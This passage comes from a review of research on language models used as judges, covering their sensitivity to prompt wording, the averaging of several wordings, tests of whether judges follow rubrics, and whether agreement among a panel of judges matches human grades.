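| Relevance | A or B | 24 | -3.4 points |

Models from the same company are likely to share weaknesses, so the researchers also grouped the judges by developer. After that adjustment, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest change they considered meaningful in practice.

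Coherence ratings changed about three times as much as verdicts on factual accuracy, although the coherence instructions were nearly identical (one began "Rate the coherence of this text" and another "Score this text's coherence"). Much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and ratings of 4 and 5 into "high", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point.

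A two-way choice can also hide a change. If a rewording makes a judge less sure of a "yes", the recorded verdict stays the same, but the same shift on a five-point scale might turn a 4 into a 3. The small losses on the other tasks therefore don't prove that judges are more consistent on them.

The judges also seem to have lacked a clear standard for each coherence score. The most accurate one matched the experts' rounded average rating on 45.2% of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched on 34.8%. If a judge doesn't clearly distinguish a 3 from a 4, even a trivial change of wording may change its score.

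### Why the first version was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. It had only 75 items, which they had written directly into the program's code but described as taken from existing benchmarks. In every pair of candidates, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked accurate and perfectly stable.

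One of the factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of the answers, so that "yes" meant the response contained errors. A judge that applied both wordings correctly gave opposite answers for the same response, and the benchmark counted this as a change of verdict.

The new version uses items from four human-labeled collections and shows each pair of candidates in both orders. All five instructions for a task have the same meaning and ask for the same answers. The new version also retracts the first version's conclusion, based on three Anthropic models, that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. With 25 judges, the choice of judge matters about as much as the task. On coherence alone, the losses differ by 27 points between the steadiest and least steady judges.

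No one has independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. A reader might, for example, call a statement "factually correct" but not "accurate" if it leaves out an important detail. But the instructions are short and similar, so differences in meaning probably explain little of the result.

### Five wordings of longer prompts

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used longer prompts and reported a much larger effect. They combined 12 datasets with several grading tasks to make 33 test settings. Five models judged each setting with five wordings of the prompt, for a total of 825 conditions. One wording was the original, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four.

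The paper's main statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of grades. The paper gives four figures that are easy to confuse.

| Fleiss' kappa | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | Five runs of the same prompt by the same model |
| 0.40 | Five wordings given to the same model, averaged over tasks and models |
| 0.24 | Undefined, but probably agreement across both models and wordings |
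| 0.80 | Human annotators who worked from the different wordings |

The paper reports a drop from 0.89 to 0.24. The 0.24 is close to the average of two other figures in the text, 0.214 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for rating scales. If these figures pool all the models, they include disagreement between models as well as the effect of wording. The 0.40 figure better measures how rewording the prompt affects a single judge.

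The human figure is hard to compare with the others because Subasic and colleagues say they normalized it to a range of 0 to 1, while kappa normally runs from -1 to 1. If they rescaled that whole range, the human figure of 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and people would still have been more consistent than the judges, but by 0.20 instead of 0.40.

Agreement between repeated runs also depends on how much randomness the model is allowed. The kappa of 0.89 comes from a randomness setting close to zero. At a setting of 0.7, repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39. Rewording therefore reduced agreement about as much as a fairly ordinary amount of randomness did.

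A low kappa can also make verdicts seem to change more often than they do. On yes/no tasks, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, yet the average kappas for these tasks were between 0.26 and 0.39. This can happen if most verdicts are yes or most are no, because that lowers kappa. On rating scales, Fleiss' kappa, like plain kappa, treats a small change in rating the same as a large one.

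Ratings, however, often changed. In 41.3% of the cases with a rating scale, no score was given under three or more of the five wordings. The original wording produced the majority score in 44.0% of cases. If that is a share of all rating-scale cases, including those with no majority, the original wording disagreed with the majority in about 15%.

Some of the rewordings changed more than the phrasing. One paraphrase of the MT-Bench prompt replaces the original list of qualities with coherence and informativeness, and another lists clarity and usefulness. For some summary criteria, one of the five prompts also includes a reference summary. Human annotators rated how similar the tasks in paired prompts were, and the average was only 76 out of 100. Agreement between verdicts across the MT-Bench prompts was among the lowest, with a kappa of 0.28, partly because the prompts asked the judge about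 different qualities.

### When the average stays the same

A judge can agree with people equally well under two wordings while giving many different verdicts. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers right or wrong and makes 20 mistakes under each wording, so its accuracy is 80% both times. No verdict changes if the mistakes fall on the same 20 answers, but 40 verdicts change if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap.

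Subasic and colleagues found something similar on the three datasets with public human scores. The best of the five wordings had correlations with human scores of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49, compared with 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original. Searching for a better wording would therefore have raised the correlation by at most 0.02, although individual scores often changed. A developer who checks only the correlation would miss these changes, which matter to the students whose essays are being scored.

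Steady correlations don't guarantee steady rankings of models. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each wording, using 100 outputs per task. For one set of conversations, the ranking never changed. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading test, models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. The four models may have answered these questions about equally well, in which case a few changed scores could reorder them. The researchers didn't measure how often the ranking would change if the same wording were repeated.

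Larger differences between prompts can affect average agreement too. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each wrote one prompt for a yes/no verdict, one for a grade from 0 to 3 and one for choosing between two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. The judges were GPT-4o and two small open models, and Arabzadeh and Clarke compared the judges' verdicts with official human labels.

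When GPT-4o chose between passages using model-written prompts, it agreed with the human order 84.9% of the time, and this rate varied little from prompt to prompt. With human-written prompts, the average was 57.8% and the standard deviation was about 37 points. The spread would be roughly that large if two thirds of the human-written prompts worked as well as the model-written ones and the rest almost never produced a correct choice. Some prompts probably failed outright, perhaps because GPT-4o gave its answers in an unexpected form.

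In Arabzadeh and Clarke's figures for the human-written prompts, yes/no verdicts and choices between passages vary much more than 0-to-3 grades for all three judges, although the paper calls the grades the most sensitive to the prompt. The prompt writers worked independently from a shared guideline, so their prompts could differ in content as well as wording. The study is good evidence that a careless prompt can ruin a judge's performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording alone.

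### Close cases change most

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two prompts on pairs of responses that were deliberately close in quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged responses to ten questions 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

The result is quite uncertain. With 20 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, even if the cases are independent. The second prompt also told the judge to work step by step, so it was more than a rewording.

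Some majority verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. In a larger experiment with 29 questions, Yagubyan estimated that the majority of 20 trials matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. At that rate, two sets of 20 trials would disagree in roughly 6% of cases. The rewording therefore probably caused some of the five changes, but not all of them.

Verdicts on close pairs also changed when the prompt stayed the same. In the larger experiment, the minority verdict appeared in an average of 13.6% of trials, but the questions fell into two groups, with averages of 2.9% for 14 questions and 23.6% for the other 15. Readers can learn little from a judge's overall flip rate unless they know how many close cases the test contained.

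### Does a detailed rubric make verdicts steadier?

Most of the changed coherence ratings moved by one point, and a rubric that describes what separates a 3 from a 4 might prevent that. But a rubric also contains more text that could be reworded, and each added criterion leaves room for interpretation. The best test would be to reword both a short instruction and a full rubric several times and have the same judge apply every version to the same outputs, but none of these studies did that.

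The results from Subasic and colleagues weakly suggest that verdicts change less under rewording when the prompts are more detailed. Agreement across wordings was highest for checking whether an answer is grounded in the evidence, with a kappa of 0.69, followed by 0.47 for correctness. Both sets of prompts described every score level and gave the judge evidence or a correct answer. The MT-Bench prompts, which only named criteria, had a kappa of 0.28. However, the tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the higher agreement to the level descriptions, and having the evidence or the correct answer may have mattered more.

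A detailed prompt called UMBRELA also did well in the study by Arabzadeh and Clarke. It breaks relevance into parts such as trustworthiness and how well a passage matches the searcher's intent. It was among the best prompts for grades from 0 to 3 with all three judges, which shows that it works with different models but not that it would still work if reworded.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how the level of detail in the instructions affects verdicts. Ten recent reasoning models checked 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers. Their instructions were minimal, short with examples, or long with detailed rules and more examples. Changing the level of detail altered 2.5% of the verdicts. It altered 17.5% of the verdicts on the 47 answers that the judges disagreed about most, but this rate was bound to be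 higher because the researchers selected those answers for the disagreement.

Many of these changes may be random. Changing how much the judges reasoned had no significant effect on accuracy, but it altered 2.0% of all verdicts and 13.5% of verdicts on the 47 difficult answers. If these figures are a fair estimate of random changes, the instruction's level of detail accounts for only half a percentage point overall and 4 points on the difficult answers.

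Longer instructions hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but they changed the kind of mistakes the judges made. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted, compared with 52.4% with the long prompt. More detail made the judges stricter, but that doesn't mean it made their verdicts more consistent.

### Are stronger judges less sensitive?

Stronger judges may be somewhat steadier, but the evidence is mixed. In results from Bellibatlu and colleagues, rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence by 33.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and by 18.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger one. The drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 6.2 points, although that figure may be too low because Gemini's agreement with itself was barely above the 90% cutoff. Opus also ran with more randomness than the other judges because it didn't support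 the setting that reduces it.

Size made no consistent difference among three Qwen3 models. On relevance, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points, respectively. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models, and most of its judges are small or medium-sized.

Two other studies report that stronger judges are less sensitive to wording, but neither gives strong evidence. Arabzadeh and Clarke describe GPT-4o as more consistent than the two small models. But with human-written prompts for yes/no verdicts, GPT-4o's agreement with people varied more than the small models' did. Peng and colleagues compared a default prompt with a strict one and a flexible one on records of programming tasks. The strict prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker judge, by 11.8 points, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, the strongest judge there, by 9.2. These prompts also changed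 the standard for judging, so the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

### Averaging over several wordings

If the choice of wording adds random error, a developer can reduce that error by giving the judge the same instruction in several wordings and averaging the scores. Subasic and colleagues tried several ways of combining their five wordings and measured how well the scores from each method correlated with human scores.

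| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Best single wording | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Majority score, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Majority score, dropping outputs without one | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The last row looks best, but the comparison is unfair because that method leaves out the outputs on which the wordings disagreed most, which are probably also the hardest to grade. Among the methods that keep every output, the plain average did best on two of the three datasets. It raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12 over the original wording, far more than choosing the best single wording did.

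A standard formula explains why. If each wording's scores have a correlation of r with human scores, and the scores from any two wordings have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of k wordings has a correlation with human scores of

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

This assumes that the scores vary equally under every wording. With r at 0.46 and ρ at 0.65, averaging five wordings gives about 0.54, close to the results in the table. Ten would give 0.56, and adding more could not raise it above 0.57. If ρ were 1, averaging would gain nothing. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between wordings, so it doesn't help when a judge overlooks the same mistake under every wording.

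Five wordings also cost about five times as much as one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict when the first score would match the majority, and used more wordings only in the other cases. This reduced the average to about two calls per output. Training the model required 369,625 examples, which makes sense for a company that grades millions of outputs but not for a single study.

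The benefit of using several wordings may have little to do with the wordings themselves. Averaging repeated scores from a single prompt, as Murugadoss and colleagues did, can reduce error in the same way. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one prompt. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement from repeating a prompt came within three to five votes. Yagubyan found that a majority of three trials was enough to match the 50-trial verdict 90% of the time on average, but the 15 less stable questions needed 15 trials.

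If a judge's verdict depends on a particular phrase, repeating the prompt will reproduce the error, but a different wording may expose it. A developer could send the outputs whose verdicts change with the wording to a human grader and accept the rest. The wordings must all express the same standard, however. Averaging a prompt about creativity with one about clarity mixes two judgments, and the resulting score may be stable without measuring either quality well.

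## Does agreement with humans show that the judge understands the task?

No, because a judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Good answers are often longer and more fluent than bad ones, so a judge that rewarded only length and fluency would agree with people fairly often. A better test is to change the output or the standard and check whether the verdict changes when it should. A small model from 2024 often failed such tests. Recent reasoning models mostly follow a clearly stated standard, though judges can still miss subtle changes in what an output claims.

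### What would count as understanding

Suppose a judge scores the story about Marta for logicality. The score should rise if the letter came from her sister instead of from next week, and stay the same if the story said "dinner" instead of "supper". It should also rise if the instruction explained that letters from the future are normal in Marta's world, even though the story hadn't changed. A judge that reliably passes all three kinds of test understands the task in the sense that matters for grading.

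Ordinary agreement studies run none of these tests. They compare outputs that differ in many ways at once, so a judge can pick the better one without assessing the quality in question. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple predictors only the surface form of two responses. The predictors matched the labels on 55% to 67% of pairs in five public datasets, where guessing would match about half. On MT-Bench, they matched 67.4% of the human votes. GPT-4's 85% agreement there is much higher, so it probably used more than surface features, but much of that agreement could have been reached without understanding either answer.

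The same study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers edited claims and measured how often the verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant edit and how often it changed after a relevant one. Both rates are necessary because a judge could score 100% on the first by never changing its verdict, or 100% on the second by always changing it.

Human annotators decided which edits were relevant. Some relevant edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened it, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cutoffs so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after an irrelevant edit. At those cutoffs, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits, but only 31.9% changed after relevant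 ones. All seven judges detected widened claims more often than strengthened ones.

The result shows that a judge can be very consistent and still overlook the quality it is supposed to measure. It doesn't mean that judges miss two thirds of all important differences, because these edits were small and a cutoff that keeps verdicts stable also hides small changes in the score.

Newer judges seem good at ignoring irrelevant changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added surface noise, such as informal sentence endings, to otherwise fixed inputs. A GPT judge changed about 2% of its verdicts after any one type of noise, while a Llama judge changed about 12% after informal endings.

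### Could judges just be rewarding familiar text?

Murugadoss and colleagues compared human grades with each output's perplexity, which reflects how familiar the text is to a model and requires no grading instructions. On content criteria, such as fluency and readability, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human grades, compared with 0.44 for the scores from prompted judges. A judge might therefore agree with people just by rewarding text that resembles its training data.

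The details make this much less worrying. For each content criterion that Murugadoss and colleagues list separately, the table shows the correlation for perplexity and the average correlation for the three prompts.

| Criterion | Average of the three prompts | Perplexity | Lead of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.309 | 0.731 | +0.422 |
| Harmlessness | 0.721 | 1.000 | +0.279 |
| Fluency | 0.312 | 0.430 | +0.118 |
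| Completeness | 0.707 | 0.764 | +0.057 |
| Metacognition | 0.407 | 0.374 | -0.033 |
| Insightfulness | 0.370 | 0.266 | -0.104 |
| Naturalness | 0.459 | 0.274 | -0.185 |

The perfect correlation for harmlessness probably comes from a tiny sample, since any two outputs with different grades give a correlation of 1 or -1. Murugadoss and colleagues don't say how many outputs had a harmlessness grade, so the figure isn't reliable evidence until someone checks the sample size.

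If harmlessness is excluded, perplexity averages 0.47 on the remaining six criteria, and the three prompts average 0.42 to 0.45. If readability is also excluded, perplexity's average falls to 0.42, below all three prompts. Its lead on content therefore comes mainly from these two criteria, one of which is doubtful.

Perplexity also did poorly on tasks where fluent text can easily be wrong or irrelevant. On the TopicalChat conversations, its correlation with human grades was 0.19, compared with about 0.42 for prompted judges. On the reasoning steps in Roscoe, it was 0.16, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 for prompted judges.

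A judge that simply rewarded low perplexity couldn't agree with people better than perplexity itself does. When Llama 3 70B judged whether replies in a conversation were grounded in the facts provided, its prompted scores had a correlation of about 0.30 with human grades, compared with only 0.08 for its perplexity, so it must have used something besides the text's familiarity.

The study has no perplexity result for GPT-4 Turbo, probably because OpenAI doesn't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate it. Even with a generic instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average correlation of 0.414 with human grades, while the best perplexity result for any model was 0.333. Familiarity, as measured by the other models' perplexity, therefore can't account for GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with humans, though its own perplexity might have matched human grades more closely.

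Familiarity can still bias a judge that mostly responds to other things. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges, including Llama 3.1, favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges' preference for responses from their own model family. Those responses had an average log-probability per token of -0.69, compared with -1.38 for others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%.

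The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Clear writing may be both easier to predict and better, in which case the judge would be right to prefer it. A more direct test would be to rewrite responses to make them less predictable without making them worse.

### One overall impression behind many ratings

A generic instruction doesn't specify which criterion the human graders rated. The judge gives each story one score for quality, and the researchers compare these scores with human ratings for coherence, surprise, empathy and other criteria. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an average correlation of 0.414, possibly because the human ratings for different criteria largely reflect one overall impression of each text.

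Suppose the human ratings of any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, entirely because of a shared impression. That impression then has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each rating. If the judge's score has a correlation of q with the impression and captures nothing else, its correlation with every criterion is

$$r = q\sqrt{\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5 and q is 0.6, r is 0.42, almost exactly GPT-4's result. A judge with a fairly rough sense of overall quality could therefore match GPT-4 without distinguishing between any of the criteria. The gain from giving GPT-4 the criterion's name is better evidence that it distinguishes criteria, but that gain was small.

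Some early research supports this reading. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage a particular quality, and concluded in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* that the LLM judges of the time confused one criterion with another.

Even careful ratings of different qualities in an essay can rise and fall together, because a student who organizes an essay well often also has a good vocabulary. For this reason, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that a raw correlation between ratings isn't evidence of "halo", the error in which a grader's general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. After removing the effect of overall essay quality, it found an average halo of 0.26 among model judges. The figure for the same human graders ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one method of calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so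 these results can't show whether model judges or people have more halo.

There is also direct evidence that judges can distinguish individual qualities from their overall preference. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 individual attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two judges with a strong bias toward one position. If their attribute ratings had only repeated their overall preferences, they would have disagreed about the attributes too.

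In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They disagreed about which of these qualities mattered more. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 23 selected cases, with 92.3% agreement on attributes and 62.1% on the overall winner.

Human graders may have been less careful to keep the criteria apart in the older datasets, so these results don't rule out a shared impression there. The 85.9% average also includes attributes that are easy to see. When two judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate and 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer.

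### Reversing the answer or the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on the response at all. The judge, an open model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, checked responses from four small models against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of each criterion, without showing it the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, where 50% is chance.

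Even a perfect judge's verdicts could be this predictable. Suppose half of the criteria are easy and 90% of responses meet them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. Anyone who can recognize a hard criterion can predict 90% of the correct verdicts without reading a response. Asgari and colleagues therefore consider the finding consistent with the rubric setting the standard, as it is meant to.

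Bagaria and colleagues recognized that differences in difficulty could explain the result, so they ran two further tests. In one, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote two responses to each of about 500 conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to break it. The judge should have passed the first and failed the second.

| Verdicts on the two responses | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
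| Passed the good one, failed the bad one | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
| Failed the good one, passed the bad one | 17.8% |

A judge that guessed at random on each response would get 25% of the pairs right. Qwen's verdicts on individual responses matched the intended answer about 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because Mistral-7B didn't write the response it was asked for, although the researchers did inspect the pairs.

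The other test kept the response and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. But in most of the remaining cases, it marked the response as failing both versions, which can be correct. For example, a response that never mentions ambulances fails both a criterion that requires it to recommend an ambulance and the reversed criterion that requires it to advise against one. The cases where the verdict didn't change as expected therefore can't all be counted as failures to read the criterion.

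Neither test included a strong judge. The closest evidence on strong judges comes from the security reports of Asgari and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly responded to relevant changes in the output when it used hand-written checks.

A similar test with images also suggests that newer and larger judges do better. *NegT2IBench* (2026) asked judges whether an image met a requirement, then asked the negated question. The answer should always flip, and it did for 77.5% of requirements with Qwen3-VL-32B and 40.7% with the older, smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But even one of the two largest judges lost 16.9 points of agreement when requirements used negated wording.

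### When 1 means excellent

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges by reversing the rating scale. One version of the rubric defined 5 as excellent and 1 as very poor, and the other swapped these descriptions but kept the same criterion. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grade in both versions once a score of s on the reversed scale is converted to 6 - s.

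The researchers also repeated the normal version as a baseline. The table shows how often a judge gave exactly the same score, after conversion, for two of the five datasets. SummEval uses a five-point scale, and the MT-Bench prompt uses a ten-point scale.

| Judge | SummEval, repeated | SummEval, reversed | MT-Bench, repeated | MT-Bench, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 74.4% | 58.9% |
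| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 95.6% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 64.3% | 52.3% |

Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets, and by more than two points in 30 of them. Agreement fell more for Qwen3.5-122B than for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five datasets. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by about four points on SummEval and 15.5 on MT-Bench, but did not fall on JudgeBench. The OpenAI models other than gpt-oss-120B seem to have graded smaller samples, so their figures are less precise.

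Kim and colleagues treat these losses as violations of the rubric's meaning. The same figures also show that the judges mostly followed it. If a judge ignored the new descriptions and kept giving the same number, an 8 on the ten-point scale would convert to a 3 (11 minus 8). No whole number equals 11 minus itself, so such a judge would never agree with its original score. The judges agreed at least half the time, even though a one-point shift counted as disagreement.

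The results don't separate one-point shifts from cases in which the judge forgot to reverse the scale. The researchers also didn't test people, who might make mistakes too when 1 means excellent. Still, a judge that responded only to the descriptions would have performed just as well with the scale reversed, so the numbers on the scale clearly had some effect on the scores.

### When the rule forbids choosing a winner

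Reversing a scale changes how scores are written but not the standard behind them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow an unusual standard. In one example, someone asks how to get to campus. One response gives two options and mentions the cost, and the other picks one option in a few words. Each is better on two criteria, and the rubric doesn't say which criteria matter more. Under the study's explicit rule, the judge could pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, the judge had to say the result was undetermined.

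Six open models without reasoning struggled with this rule even when they received only a list of which response was better on each criterion. They made no mistakes when one response was better overall under the rule or when the two were equal. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time. When they chose the same response in both presentation orders, it was always the one that won more criteria, although the rule explicitly banned majority voting.

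Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In a separate test, three open models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicting lists. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, so even a fairly small model could follow the rule when it reasoned first.

Following the rule is harder when the judge must also read the responses. The judges saw 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. Of these 400 presentations, Qwen3-8B wrongly picked a winner in 84, the larger Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, in none. GPT-6.1 Sol also got all 400 of the other cases right. When the researchers didn't specify how to resolve conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. But this is good evidence that a strong judge's verdicts depend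 on the stated standard.

In 119 of those 176 verdicts, GPT-6.1 Sol didn't state how it had prioritized the conflicting criteria. A generic instruction doesn't set these priorities, so the judge has to set its own in every comparison. Its verdicts may match people's because its priorities happen to match theirs, and that agreement could disappear with a different group of users.

An older benchmark, from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), tested shifts across a wider range of standards. Ten models answered prompts under 50 principles, such as preferring concise language without jargon, and scoring models had to rank the answers by the stated principle. Yu, Zeng and colleagues found that the scoring models of the time adapted poorly to new principles. Four language models produced the rankings that counted as correct, and people then checked them, so a high score partly measures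 agreement with other models.

Even a strong judge may replace a literal rule with a looser one. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an OpenAI judge had to check responses against a list of more than 20 banned words. It sometimes reported a word that wasn't in the response, or objected to a related word that wasn't on the list. An audit of the 18 verdicts where the judge disagreed with a second judge found one of these errors in 16. These errors were rarer with lists of 8 and 11 words.

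### Disagreement isn't proof of misunderstanding either

A judge can apply the written standard correctly and still disagree with the human grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the same description of an "engaging" reply for two sets of conversations. On PersonaChat, no judge matched the human score exactly more than 26.7% of the time. Adding one point to every score raised exact agreement to at least 69.5% for all the judges, but it worsened agreement on the other set. The human graders had apparently rated each reply relative to others in the same set, which the written description didn't mention.

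People can also disagree about the facts a rule applies to. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol their explicit rule and 23 pairs of responses for which four people had agreed that each response was better in some respect. The model picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, it had judged that the criteria didn't conflict and had applied the rule correctly to that assessment.

The researchers then applied the rule to human ratings alone. When they used a person's own ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, the rule contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of three other people for the same responses, it did so in 28.8%. A judge that matched those three people's average ratings and applied the rule perfectly would therefore contradict the fourth person's choice more than a quarter of the time.

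A judge can also give a wrong verdict even when its internal activations contain information about the right one. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of 64 open judges, using human labels. The classifiers recovered the correct preference with a score of 0.846, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled labels. They still scored 0.686 after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and similar features. On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the classifiers did no better than the judge's own scores.

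## If several judges agree, are they closer to the human answer?

Judges that agree are not necessarily closer to the human answer. They may all recognize the same quality or all make the same mistake, and the agreement looks the same either way. Agreement is a fairly good sign on tasks with a checkable answer, but on subjective qualities, judges often share an opinion that people don't. A panel of several judges usually agrees with people better than its average member does, but often no better than its best member.

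### Why researchers rely on agreement

A second or third judge costs little, so researchers without human grades often report how well their judges agree. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, had four judges rank the tested models. The rankings were almost identical, and the paper treats this as a sign that the judges responded to real differences in quality. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority vote of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and justifies this partly by how often the three agree.

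The mathematical case for panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine.

Model judges are unlikely to make independent errors. Companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the models may acquire the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. Han and Kim found a small example while checking their judges before an experiment. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response should fail if it asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, models from different companies, both passed a response that consisted only of questions asking for more information. Haiku did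 so despite correctly writing in its explanation that the response should fail.

### Clarifying the rubric

Clarifying the parts of a rubric that judges interpret differently is an obvious way to reduce their disagreement. Han and Kim tested whether it also brings the judges' grades closer to people's. Their panel had three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. The judges graded news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and replies from Topical-Chat conversations.

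The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into separate clauses. They used a fifth of the data to find the clauses the judges disagreed on most, then had Opus rewrite those clauses more clearly. Opus saw the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons, but no human grades. As a control, Opus also rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

The table shows agreement under all six versions of the rubric. It reports agreement among the judges as Krippendorff's alpha. The statistic for agreement with people differs by dataset, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

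| Version of the rubric | Summaries: judges | Summaries: people | Medical: judges | Medical: people | Dialogue: judges | Dialogue: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
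| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Published judging prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance. On the summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while agreement with the experts changed by -0.007 (95% confidence interval -0.037 to 0.021). Clarifying other clauses hardly changed agreement among the judges, so the gain came from choosing the disputed ones.

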